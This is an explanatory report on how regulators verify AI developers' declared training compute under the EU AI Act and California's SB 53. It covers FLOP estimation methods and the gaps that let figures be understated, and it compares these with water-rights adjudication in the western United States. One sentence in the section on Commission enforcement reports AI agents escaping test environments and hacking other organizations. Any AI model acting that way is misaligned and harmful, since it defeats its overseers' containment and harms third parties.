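# Verifying AI developers' declared compute use when regulators cannot observe it

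## What must developers declare about their compute, and what can regulators see?

Training compute is the amount of computation a developer uses to make an AI model. Lawmakers in the European Union and several American states use it to decide which models and companies carry extra legal duties. They chose it because models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, and because a developer can estimate the number before training starts. But usually only the developer knows the number. A regulator receives a declaration, which is the developer's own statement of how much compute it used and for what, and has few ways to check it.

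### Compute and its units

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, explains that "compute" commonly means either the hardware or the amount of work the hardware does on a task. The laws concern the amount of work, which is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A floating-point operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as an addition, on numbers with a decimal point.

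Legal thresholds are set in FLOP, which measure the total amount of compute used. This unit is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which chip makers use to advertise speed. The article likens the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP per second the car's speed. A developer with slow chips can therefore still cross a legal threshold by running them for long enough.

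Companies often record their compute use in chip-hours. One chip-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour (a GPU-hour, if the chip is a graphics processing unit). Converting chip-hours to FLOP requires knowing the chip's actual speed, which is always lower than its advertised peak. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a plausible rate for Nvidia's H100, does about 1.4 × 10^18 operations in an hour. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP takes roughly seven million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips working for 29 days.

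A training run is one stretch of that work, during which software adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, to fit data. Most models go through several runs. Pre-training comes first and uses a very large body of data to give the model its general knowledge. Fine-tuning on narrower data follows, often with reinforcement learning, in which software rewards good answers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* reports that there is no agreed standard for which of these stages count toward "training compute", and that most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run.

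A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a model or its developer acquires legal duties. The two that matter most at present are 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 FLOP in California. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives figures for some well-known models. DeepSeek reported 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for V3, and Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1-405B. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5, 2.1 × 10^25 and 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, are outside estimates by the research group Epoch AI. Three of the four figures are above the EU threshold and none is above California's, though GPT-5 would exceed that too if its true figure were a little over one and a half times the estimate.

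### What the EU asks for

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets duties for general-purpose models in tiers. For the lowest tier, the European Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Developers of these models must provide documentation and a summary of their training data.

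Article 51 sets the higher threshold, 10^25 FLOP of cumulative compute. The Act presumes that a model above it has "high-impact capabilities" and classes it as posing systemic risk. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer may try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model, exceptionally, poses no such risk, and the Commission decides. The EU's cumulative count includes pre-training, fine-tuning and synthetic data generation (running one model to write training material for another).

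Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest, once a model meets the condition or it becomes known that it will. The developer may therefore have to notify before it has used the compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, proposes that the duty apply when a developer commits resources to pre-training. It also recommends clearer guidance on how sure a developer must be that it will cross the threshold. A notification made that early is a forecast, so if a regulator later finds a different figure, the developer did not necessarily lie.

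Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers to keep technical documentation for their general-purpose models. Under Annex XI, it must include the computational resources used for training (for example, the number of FLOP), the training time, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. Developers must give the documentation to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, on request, but they don't have to publish it.

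The energy figure could be a useful check on the FLOP figure if it comes from an electricity meter, since there are few meters for FLOP. But Annex XI allows a developer that doesn't know its energy consumption to estimate it from the compute, in which case the two figures will agree even if the compute figure is wrong.

Developers whose models were on the market before 2 August 2025 have longer to comply, until 2 August 2027, according to EUbusiness.

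### What the American laws ask for

The first compute threshold in force anywhere was set by President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP to the federal government, or above 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. It also required reports on large computing clusters, meaning those with a capacity above 10^20 operations per second and fast internal networking. The government would have learned from the cluster reports how much computation a company was able to do, and neither the AI Act nor the California law has a similar requirement.

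California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", those who have trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations (Inside Global Tech, *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation*, 2025). This count includes the original run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other "material modifications" (Davis Polk, *California Governor Signs Transparency Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*). Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties.

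The law does not require developers to disclose their compute totals. Frontier developers publish transparency reports and report serious incidents, and the larger ones also publish a safety framework, but none of these documents has to include a FLOP figure. Each company calculates its own total and uses it to decide whether the law applies to it. If a company publishes nothing, the state cannot tell whether its models are small, it has miscounted, or it is hiding a model.

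The rule leaves open whose operations count, so compute could be miscounted. A Lawfare analysis discusses two hard cases. In the first, a company fine-tunes somebody else's very large model. Counting all the compute behind that model may turn an ordinary business with a customized chatbot into a frontier developer, but excluding the earlier compute may let a serious developer that builds on a free model escape the rule. The second is distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one and becomes nearly as capable with far less compute. From 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

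*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of California's SB 53, traces similar frameworks in New York and Illinois to that law. New York's RAISE Act also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois counterpart is Senate Bill 315. The study's title describes its reading of SB 53, under which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and gives public bodies some power to verify their claims about risks and safeguards. The companies making those claims have already identified themselves as above the threshold.

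### What a regulator can do with a declaration

The Commission has had the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, it can first demand documentation and any further information it needs to judge compliance. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. After that it can require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

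Article 91 is the more useful of the Commission's two investigative powers for checking compute. It lets the Commission request the Annex XI file and then the records behind it, but the developer wrote or selected everything the Commission receives. An Article 92 evaluation gets officials closer to the model, but it is designed to test what the model can do. A model's abilities are poor evidence of its compute because better algorithms keep lowering the computation a given ability requires.

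Regulators also have no obvious power to inspect a model developer's premises. For models, Mondaq describes only requests and evaluations. It describes on-site inspections and interviews, under Article 75a, in connection with AI systems (the products built on a model) that fall under the AI Office's exclusive competence.

Under the EU AI Act, a developer that ignores a request, answers it incorrectly or misleadingly, or obstructs an evaluation faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, according to Rahman, and the state's Attorney General enforces it (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation*, 2025). California's SB 53 forbids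 false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a wrong compute total probably would not count as one. In both jurisdictions, the size of the fine matters less if nobody can tell a false compute figure from a true one.

The AI Office can also get information from people other than the developer. It runs an anonymous reporting tool for engineers, contractors and others who work with model developers (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026). Someone inside a company could use it to report a training run that the company never mentioned. The Commission could then act, because Article 52 lets it designate a model as posing systemic risk even when nobody has notified it. A second channel takes complaints from companies that build products on another developer's model, but they are less likely to know how the developer trained it.

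Regulators also need staff to check declared figures. At the European Commission's AI Office, 40 of the 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

### How the Commission has used its powers

The European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers its first tool of choice, and says it may use its enforcement powers where those talks are not enough.

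Within weeks, in late August 2026, the AI Office sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, calls this the first regulatory move under the Act. Mondaq divides the requests into two sets. The first covered safety and security, outside evaluations, and the monitoring of models already on the market. The second, sent to companies that had published no detailed summary of their training data, covered copyright and transparency. Neither description mentions compute.

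*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Whether a developer is in that group depends largely on the 10^25 FLOP threshold, and therefore on what it has told the Commission about its compute. A company that understated its compute could avoid both the systemic-risk duties and the additional questions.

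Mätzler adds that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, the rules for AI systems allow a company to leave a simple request unanswered, though it can be fined for a misleading answer. Under the rules for models, Mondaq treats requests as binding. It is unclear from published accounts whether the August recipients had to answer.

In October, the Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about episodes that summer in which their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other organizations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

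After four months, no public account shows the Commission using any of these powers to check a compute figure. It may have raised the subject in the compliance dialogues, which are private.

### Is it true that regulators cannot observe compute?

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the arrangements in the EU, the US and the UK in April 2026 and found that all three relied on figures that developers reported. None had an independent technical way to check whether those figures were accurate or whether developers had disclosed every relevant run.

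The finding is a little broader than its evidence supports. The American rule that Ansari examined, Executive Order 14110, had been revoked more than a year earlier. In the UK, the AI Security Institute tests models by voluntary agreement with developers, so there is no statutory declaration to verify. That leaves the EU, where the Commission has since gained the power to demand documents and punish false answers, but these legal powers don't supply the technical means that Ansari found missing.

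More recent evidence supports this. In November 2026, three civil society groups (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) sent European leaders an open letter, supported by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. According to a summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the signatories argued that the Act's most demanding obligations depend on developers' self-declarations and that the EU should build the capacity to verify developers' claims, including those about compute use. The signatories are campaigning for stricter enforcement, so they have an incentive to stress the gap. However, the Commission's own list of its powers includes requests, evaluations, corrective orders and fines, but not independent measurement of compute.

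Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, complains more broadly that developers' own criteria still partly define what compliance and safety mean. She also mentions a Hungarian proposal to place EU safety teams inside the laboratories. These teams might learn things about compute that no document request would reveal, though that would depend on what they had the right to inspect.

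Regulators can often see how much computing capacity a developer has, but they depend on the developer to learn how it used that capacity. Rahman points out that the largest data centres draw too much power and cover too much ground to hide, so a regulator can know that a developer has a very large cluster. Ansari notes, however, that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

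### Three questions about any declaration

Suppose a developer declares that its new model took 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A regulator relying on that statement has to ask whether the amount and stated purpose are right and whether anything is missing.

The developer has under-reported its compute if the run actually took 1.2 × 10^26 operations. In this example, under-reporting would keep the developer below California's threshold. This is the easiest of the three problems to address, because the regulator has a specific claim about a specific model and can ask for the records that should support it.

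The purpose of compute use is harder to verify. A developer could account for every chip-hour but report some as serving customers when the chips were producing synthetic training data. The EU counts generating synthetic data towards the threshold, but not serving customers. The two look much alike on the chip because both involve running a finished model, so even a perfect meter could not tell them apart.

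A developer may also train a second model and not declare it. The omission doesn't make any declared figure wrong, so checking those figures cannot reveal it. Erben and colleagues rightly treat this as a separate verification problem. They discuss comparing two ways of calculating compute, but that can only test a figure that has been declared. Whistleblower protection and the monitoring of large clusters, which they also discuss, could reveal an undeclared run.

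To check that a declaration leaves nothing out, a regulator needs to know how much compute the developer could have used in total. Compute accounting subtracts the declared and verified uses from that total to find how much compute is unaccounted for. The cluster reports under Executive Order 14110 would have given regulators some of the information they need to calculate the total.

Water law in the western United States is a useful comparison because it has dealt with the same three questions for more than a century, mostly without meters. A farmer's right to water there depends on how much the farmer actually used and whether the law recognised the purpose. Courts have had to rule on such claims decades after the water was used, often with little more evidence than the claimant's word, and in doing so they worked out who has to prove what. Where meters were installed later, the readings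 show how far off people's own reports had been.

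## How is a compute figure calculated, and how far apart can honest figures be?

Developers usually calculate a training run's compute by multiplying quantities they know, such as the number of chips or the size of the model, rather than by counting operations. Two people who do this carefully can still get different totals for the same run. A regulator needs to know how large that difference can be before it treats an odd figure as false.

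The European Commission (2025) describes the two usual methods of calculating compute in an annex to its July 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models. One starts from the hardware and the other from the model. Developers may use either, or a method of their own.

### Calculating from the hardware

The hardware formula is:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP. N is the number of chips and L is how long they ran, in seconds, so N × L is the chip-hours converted to seconds. H is the peak speed of one chip in operations per second; the European Commission uses 989 trillion for Nvidia's H100. U is utilisation, the average share of that peak the chips achieved over the run.

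A company's records should show how many chips it used and for how long, and the manufacturer publishes the peak speed. Utilisation, the share of that peak the chips actually achieve, is harder to determine. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data to move through memory or for an earlier calculation to finish, and Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20 to 60 percent. In the guidelines' example, a small model took 370,000 H100-hours, which comes to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP at an assumed utilisation of 50 percent. The same chip-hours would give 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP at 20 percent and 7.9 × 10^23 at 60 percent.

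The hardware method covers whatever the chips did, including training techniques nobody had thought of when the rules were written. But if two jobs shared a chip, it can't show what the operations were for. It also doesn't work for chips that belong to someone else, such as when a developer pays to use another company's model to write training material.

In a cluster of 100,000 chips, one fails about every half hour, and the individual logs become unwieldy. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept averages instead: how many chips took part, their utilisation and the total running time. This is reasonable, but averages give an inspector much less to compare with other records.

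### Calculating from the model

The parameter formula needs only two inputs:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. Text that the model processes twice counts twice. One model in the guidelines processed 61 billion tokens 164 times, so its D is about 10 trillion.

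The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training requires for each token. In the forward pass, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). In the backward pass, the software works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four operations per parameter.

The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and P should include only those. Suppose a model has 600 billion parameters, uses 40 billion of them for each token and trains on 15 trillion tokens. The correct figure is 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Someone who entered all 600 billion parameters would get 5.4 × 10^25 and notify the Commission unnecessarily, because the model is well below the threshold.

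A developer can do this calculation before training starts, which helps with the early notification that Article 52 requires. But a regulator has to ask for details of the model's design and the size of its dataset, which companies guard more closely than their chip-hours. This is one reason Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method as the main one for regulation.

### Llama 3.1 405B, calculated both ways

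Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, is old but still a good example because Meta disclosed enough to use both formulas. Most developers don't report their compute, and Erben and colleagues note that those who do rarely comment on their method.

The model is dense, with 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The parameter method therefore gives:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

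Training took about 30.8 million H100-hours, or 1.1 × 10^11 chip-seconds, at a utilisation of roughly 40 percent. The hardware method gives:

1.1 × 10^11 × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

The hardware figure is about 16 percent higher, partly because the parameter formula ignores computation that grows with the length of the text the model handles at once. Most of Llama's training used passages of about 8,000 tokens, but about 5 percent used passages of 131,000. Erben and colleagues report that a detailed calculation that includes this computation gives 4.06 × 10^25.

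The utilisation figure may explain the rest. If the chips averaged 35 percent instead of 40 over all 30.8 million hours, the hardware method would also give 3.8 × 10^25. A developer will overstate the total if it measures utilisation while the run is going smoothly and then applies that figure to hours that include restarts and idle time.

A bigger problem is that the utilisation figure may itself depend on the parameter formula. A common way to measure utilisation is to compare the tokens the chips process per second with the number they could process at peak speed. That comparison requires knowing how many operations one token takes, which is usually calculated from the parameter formula. If a developer then puts the result into the hardware formula for the same hours, the chips, time and peak speed cancel out, leaving 6 × P × D. The hardware estimate then matches the parameter estimate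 because both are the same calculation. The hardware estimate can be an independent check only if utilisation comes from readings taken on the chips.

### When chips do more work than the figure counts

The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, known as activations. Storing them takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard them and recalculate them later. If the software repeats the whole forward pass, each token takes eight operations per parameter instead of six. The guidelines don't count this recomputation, so a developer can correctly declare 10^25 FLOP for a run in which its chips executed about 1.3 × 10^25.

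This could mislead an inspector doing compute accounting. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a version in which data centres keep a registry of what their chips did and show that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden run. In the recomputation example, the declared FLOP are only three quarters of what the chips executed. An inspector who didn't know about recomputation might take the remaining quarter for a hidden run.

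Number precision can also cause errors. A chip takes roughly half as long to perform an operation on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers. The guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its precision. But the hardware formula uses the chip's peak speed at the precision of the run, so a developer that enters the 16-bit speed for an 8-bit run gets about half the correct figure. If several jobs with different precisions share a chip, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed of the shortest format, which may overstate the total.

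They are less convincing on extreme cases. For BitNet, a design that shrinks parameters to about one bit each, they suggest the 6 in the parameter formula could fall as low as 0.16. They get this number from the energy saved per operation, which isn't the same as the number of operations, and it is hard to reconcile with their advice to count all precisions equally.

Chips failed about every three hours during Llama 3's training, but Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that these interruptions reduced utilisation by only 1 percent. Abandoned runs could matter more. If a company trains a model halfway, discards it and starts again, the chip-hours from the first attempt don't belong to any model it will declare. The company's total chip use will then exceed the sum of its declarations, even if every declaration is accurate.

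### What the rules count as training

The largest differences between honest figures come from deciding what compute to include. Under the guidelines, training compute for a model without systemic risk is only the compute that directly changed the model's parameters. But to find out whether a model crosses 10^25 FLOP, a developer generally has to include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

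The European Commission says it can't list every activity that counts toward a compute figure because techniques change too quickly, but it gives examples of what counts and what doesn't. The recommendations in the external study by Erben and colleagues differ mainly on synthetic data.

| Use of compute | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Count | Count |
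| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Count, including rejected samples | Leave out if other models could reuse the data |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | Leave out | Leave out |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | Leave out | Leave out |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | Leave out | Leave out, but count the parent's work during distillation |
| Training reward models, which score answers | Leave out | Usually leave out |

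Suppose a developer uses a 400-billion-parameter model to generate 10 trillion tokens of synthetic data and keeps the best trillion. Generating text requires only forward passes, at two operations per parameter per token, so the total is 8 × 10^24 FLOP. All of it counts under the guidelines, because the developer had to generate the rejected text to find the good text. The developer has therefore reached 80 percent of the EU threshold before training begins. Counting only the kept text would give 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The external study would probably count none of this compute, although it acknowledges that the Act suggests counting it.

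The guidelines also count the compute used to generate rejected samples if the developer used others from the same batch, but they don't count a synthetic data experiment that fails completely. The developer decides which description fits. Since public synthetic data is exempt, a developer that publishes its dataset could apparently exclude the compute used to generate it from the total.

Reinforcement learning creates a similar difficulty because the model has to produce its own attempts before it can learn from them. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and only about 10^11 to learn from it. Counting only the learning would miss more than 99 percent of the compute. Erben and colleagues would count both, since the games were useful mainly to the model that played them.

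Language models have been less lopsided, but the later stages of training have grown. By the same study's estimate, fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on example answers, one of these later stages, added only about 1 percent to the pre-training compute. For DeepSeek's R1, a model trained to reason through problems, post-training took about 20 percent of the budget. A developer that still reports only the pre-training run would now leave out much more than it would have in 2024.

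Distillation can also keep a model's total low. If the large parent model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP and the small one 2 × 10^24, the small model falls far below the threshold under the guidelines. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that reusing a model like this can reduce the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. On that estimate, the small model could be as capable as one trained from scratch with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. They want regulators to account for this saving. That would make the threshold a better guide to capability, but the adjusted figure would no longer describe computation actually performed, so no record of chip use could confirm it.

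The gap can be even wider for combined models. A developer might build a mixture-of-experts model out of ten existing models, each of which took 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the ten, which gives 10^25 FLOP. Under the guidelines, developers should include the compute behind the weights they combine, which would give 10^26. Erben and colleagues concede that their approach could let a company hide compute among many models of similar size, but they say there is no evidence yet that companies do this.

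When one company fine-tunes another's model, it may be unclear whose compute figure should include the fine-tuning. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company could therefore use more compute than the EU's systemic-risk threshold to modify Llama without becoming its provider.

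Pistillo and Villalobos proposed a much lower limit of 15 percent for the American order that has since been revoked. They found that once fine-tuning used 14.4 percent of a language model's original compute, it improved the model's general performance by about 2 percent, which was statistically significant. That gain is small, and the result depends on experiments that weren't designed to measure such savings.

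California's law doesn't list synthetic data, so a developer could also correctly calculate two different totals for the same model, one for each jurisdiction. A regulator comparing them needs to know which activities each total includes.

### Requiring both estimates

The guidelines accept an estimate if the developer believes it is accurate to within 30 percent and documents its method, assumptions and uncertainty. For an estimate of 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the range is 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25, so a developer could report in good faith that its model is below the EU threshold when the model is above it.

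Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both a hardware estimate and a parameter estimate, so that a regulator can compare them. In the 23 models they examined for which both were available, the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They also cite earlier research that found a maximum difference of about a factor of 2. Given the spread among the 23 models, a few pairs may have differed by more than that. The sample also included only models whose developers had disclosed the necessary details, so it probably excludes companies with something to hide.

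Under the study's proposal, a difference of more than a factor of 10 between the two estimates would count as evidence of non-compliance. A regulator could ask for a more detailed justification of any estimate and the numbers behind it, and could also compare the estimates with a third one based on energy use. A gap of a factor of 4 or 5 is therefore suspicious but proves little, and the law would still have to specify who must explain it.

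The factor of 10 is too wide for deciding whether a model is above a threshold, since the EU and California thresholds are only a factor of 10 apart. Even the ordinary difference of a factor of 1.4 exceeds the guidelines' margin if a developer reports the lower figure. The test is better at catching a wrong parameter count or a dropped zero than a modest understatement.

The study also proposes combining the two estimates into one official figure. Its main text uses the geometric mean, the square root of their product, while its annex recommends the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to the lower estimate. Both means give about 4.1 × 10^25 for Llama. But for estimates of 5.5 × 10^24 and 2.2 × 10^25, the geometric mean is 1.1 × 10^25, above the EU threshold, and the harmonic mean is 8.8 × 10^24, below it.

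Either kind of average would also reward a developer for understating only one of the figures. Suppose a developer honestly reports a hardware estimate of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP but understates its token count, which lowers the parameter estimate to 7 × 10^24. The two differ by a factor of 1.7, which looks normal, but their geometric mean is 9.2 × 10^24, which puts the model below the threshold. A regulator could avoid this by using the higher estimate unless the developer explains why it is wrong.

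If a developer falsifies both sets of inputs by the same proportion, comparing the estimates won't reveal it, whichever average is used. If Meta had claimed half as many tokens and half as many chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, the estimates would have been 1.9 × 10^25 and 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the same percentage apart as the real ones. Erben and colleagues accept that their comparison can't detect this kind of fraud, and say that direct verification would require giving the regulator, or a third party it trusts, access to the hardware.

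## How does water law decide how much someone has used?

When nobody measured water use directly, as often happened in the western United States in the past, a court has to determine the amount from other evidence.

### Why the right depends on past use

Western states generally follow the doctrine of prior appropriation. The first person to take water from a stream and put it to use gains a right to keep taking it, and the date of that first use sets the right's priority. In a shortage, the holder of the oldest right takes the full amount before the holder of the next-oldest takes any. The usual summary is "first in time, first in right" (Washington State Department of Ecology, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2019).

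The use must also be beneficial, meaning that the water serves a purpose the law recognises, such as irrigation, livestock or mining. Beneficial use both creates the right and limits its size. Section 42-1402 of the Idaho Code, reproduced in Idaho LexGraph's *Adjudication of Water Rights*, forbids a court to allot more water than the claimant used for the purpose claimed. A farmer who dug a large ditch but kept it half full therefore has a right to only half of what the ditch could carry.

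Courts usually state the amount as a rate, in cubic feet per second, and sometimes as an annual volume, in acre-feet. An acre-foot is the water needed to cover one acre to a depth of one foot, or about 1,230 cubic metres. The rate is like a chip's speed, and the volume is like the total number of operations the chip performs.

Suppose a stream carries 10 cubic feet per second in a dry August, and farms that began irrigating in 1890, 1905 and 1950 have rights to 6, 3 and 4. The two older farms take their full amounts first, which leaves 1 for the 1950 farm. If the 1890 farm persuades a court that it has always used 8, the 1905 farm gets only 2 and the 1950 farm gets nothing. The neighbours therefore have good reason to look closely at the oldest farm's claim.

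### The steps of an adjudication

States settle these claims together in a general stream adjudication, a legal proceeding that covers every user of a river system. The adjudication establishes whether each claimed right is valid, what it covers and where it ranks in a shortage. It creates no new rights, according to the Washington State Department of Ecology's *Yakima River Surface Water Adjudication (Acquavella)*.

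The Nevada Division of Water Resources' *Adjudication Process Overview* describes the state's process. One or more water users petition the State Engineer, the official in charge of water rights, who can also start a case without a petition. If the State Engineer decides to proceed, the office notifies the claimants and publishes a notice in local newspapers for four consecutive weeks. Claimants then file "proofs", which are claims with supporting documents and title reports. They also pay a surveyor to map their use.

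The Division's staff investigate in the field, and the State Engineer drafts a preliminary order that divides the water among the claimants with valid rights. Claimants have at least 20 days to inspect the evidence behind it. If any object, the State Engineer holds a hearing. The State Engineer then sends the district court an order of determination, along with all the evidence and maps. Claimants who still disagree can file exceptions and argue them before the judge, who enters the decree.

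In Idaho, the case is in court from the start. Five or more water users, or a majority of them, can petition the director of the state's Department of Water Resources, who may then have the attorney general file the case. The largest Idaho case covered the Snake River and ran from 1987 to 2014. Rassier (2019), who was the department's chief lawyer for most of his career, gives an unusually detailed account of how its staff checked the claims. He says he is proud of the work, but he also records where it fell short of the department's own procedures.

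### What claimants had to file

*Notice of claim*, section 42-1409 of the Idaho Code, requires each claimant to state the source and quantity of the water, what it is for, and where and when they use it. Irrigators must give the number of acres they water in each 40-acre square. Claimants with no licence, permit or earlier decree must also give the date the water was first put to beneficial use.

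Claimants swear under penalty of perjury that all this is true. The oath had little effect in the Snake River case because the department added the wording to its form only in 2009, after nearly all the claimants had filed.

The current version of the Idaho Department of Water Resources' *Adjudication Rules* also limits a claim to the amount beneficially used or the capacity of the ditches and pumps, whichever is less. Claimants must describe this equipment, including the pumps' horsepower, and most must attach a map or an aerial photograph. An inspector can check a pump's capacity years later, which gives an upper limit on what the farm could have taken but doesn't show how many hours the pump ran.

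The same rules set a filing fee of $50 plus $1 per acre for irrigation. Claiming an extra hundred acres costs $100, which is unlikely to deter anybody.

The department also had to find the users who filed nothing. It mailed a notice to every landowner on the county tax rolls and searched its own records and those of federal farm and mining agencies for more names. When the filing period ended, staff compared the claims with the water rights they already knew about. For each right nobody had claimed, they traced the current owner of the land and sent a second notice giving at least 90 more days to file. After that, a late claim required good cause.

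This search could only find rights that had left a trace in somebody's records. But water users had a strong reason to come forward. With limited exceptions, the adjudication is conclusive for every right in the river system, so a user who stays silent risks ending up with no right at all. (A developer with an undeclared training run has the opposite incentive.)

### How staff checked the claims

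If a claim was based on a licence the department had already issued, staff could often check it using only the file. Almost all other claims, except household ones, required a visit. Idaho law let staff enter private land to investigate water use, but they generally needed permission or a court order to enter a closed building that housed a well. It is unclear whether the European Commission has a similar power to enter a model developer's premises.

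During a visit, the department's agent asked the claimant to mark the irrigated fields and ditches on a map and to produce old documents that supported the priority date. The agent was supposed to photograph any field that the claimant said was irrigated but that didn't look irrigated. Agents also looked for the remains of earlier ditches.

The department used aerial photographs for much of the remaining work. In 1998, staff and contractors began scanning images taken in 1987, the year the case started. They traced the edges of the irrigated fields on screen, and software calculated the acreage. This gave the department evidence that the claimant hadn't supplied and couldn't change afterwards. But a photograph from 1987 can't show whether a field was first irrigated in 1889 or 1902, or how much water it received.

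Idaho uses standard quantities to convert acres to water. Section 42-1401B of its code allows the director of the Idaho Department of Water Resources to apply "uniform parameters" to all the rights in a climatic region. The department starts with the irrigation water that crops in the area consume in a year. It divides this by the efficiency of the irrigation system, typically 70 to 75 percent for a modern one, and rounds the result to the nearest half acre-foot per acre.

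If crops consume 2.8 acre-feet of water per acre, a farm with 70 percent efficiency needs 4 acre-feet per acre. At 75 percent efficiency it needs 3.73, which is rounded to 3.5. On a 100-acre farm, using 75 percent instead of 70 lowers the rounded total by 50 acre-feet a year.

The irrigation season is also standard. The map in the Idaho Department of Water Resources' *Transfer Processing Memo 16* divides the state into zones, with seasons that range from May–October to mid-February–November.

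For most irrigators, Idaho determined the acreage and inferred water use from it, using standard quantities per acre. This saves a lot of work and treats neighbours alike, but the standard quantities describe what a farm should need, while the legal test is what it actually used. Unless somebody produces better evidence, a farmer who flooded the fields every week will get the same amount per acre as one who barely watered them.

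The records behind the acreage were also uneven. The court forbade the department to destroy any document it had relied on for a recommendation, but Rassier reports that many photographs in the files have no date or description. In the later years, when agents were hurrying to finish, they largely stopped collecting maps marked by claimants.

### Who has to prove what

After staff investigated a claim, the department sent the claimant a preliminary recommendation and a form for reporting errors. The department generally didn't recommend more water or more acres than the person had claimed. The director then filed 95 reports with the court, one for each part of the basin.

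Under section 42-1411 of the Idaho code, the Idaho Legislature's *Report of the director*, such a report is prima facie evidence, which is enough to establish a fact unless someone contradicts it. Anyone who disagrees with the report must produce evidence against it. The claimant always has the burden of persuasion, and so loses if the evidence on both sides is equally convincing.

Suppose a farmer claims 100 irrigated acres and the director recommends 80. The farmer has to bring evidence for the other 20, and a neighbour who thinks the true figure is 60 has to bring evidence against the 80. If neither does anything, the court can accept 80.

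Montana gives this advantage to the claimant. Its statute, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Claim to constitute prima facie evidence* (2026), makes a properly filed claim prima facie proof of its own content until the final decree. The same farmer would therefore start at 100 acres, and anyone who thought the figure too high would need evidence. The state's water department examines claims, and if this leads to an "issue remark" on a claim, the information behind the remark must be weighed too, according to FindLaw's *Montana Title 85. Water Use § 85-2-247. Purpose*. An exaggerated claim is more likely to succeed in Montana than in Idaho if neither the department nor a neighbour notices anything wrong with it.

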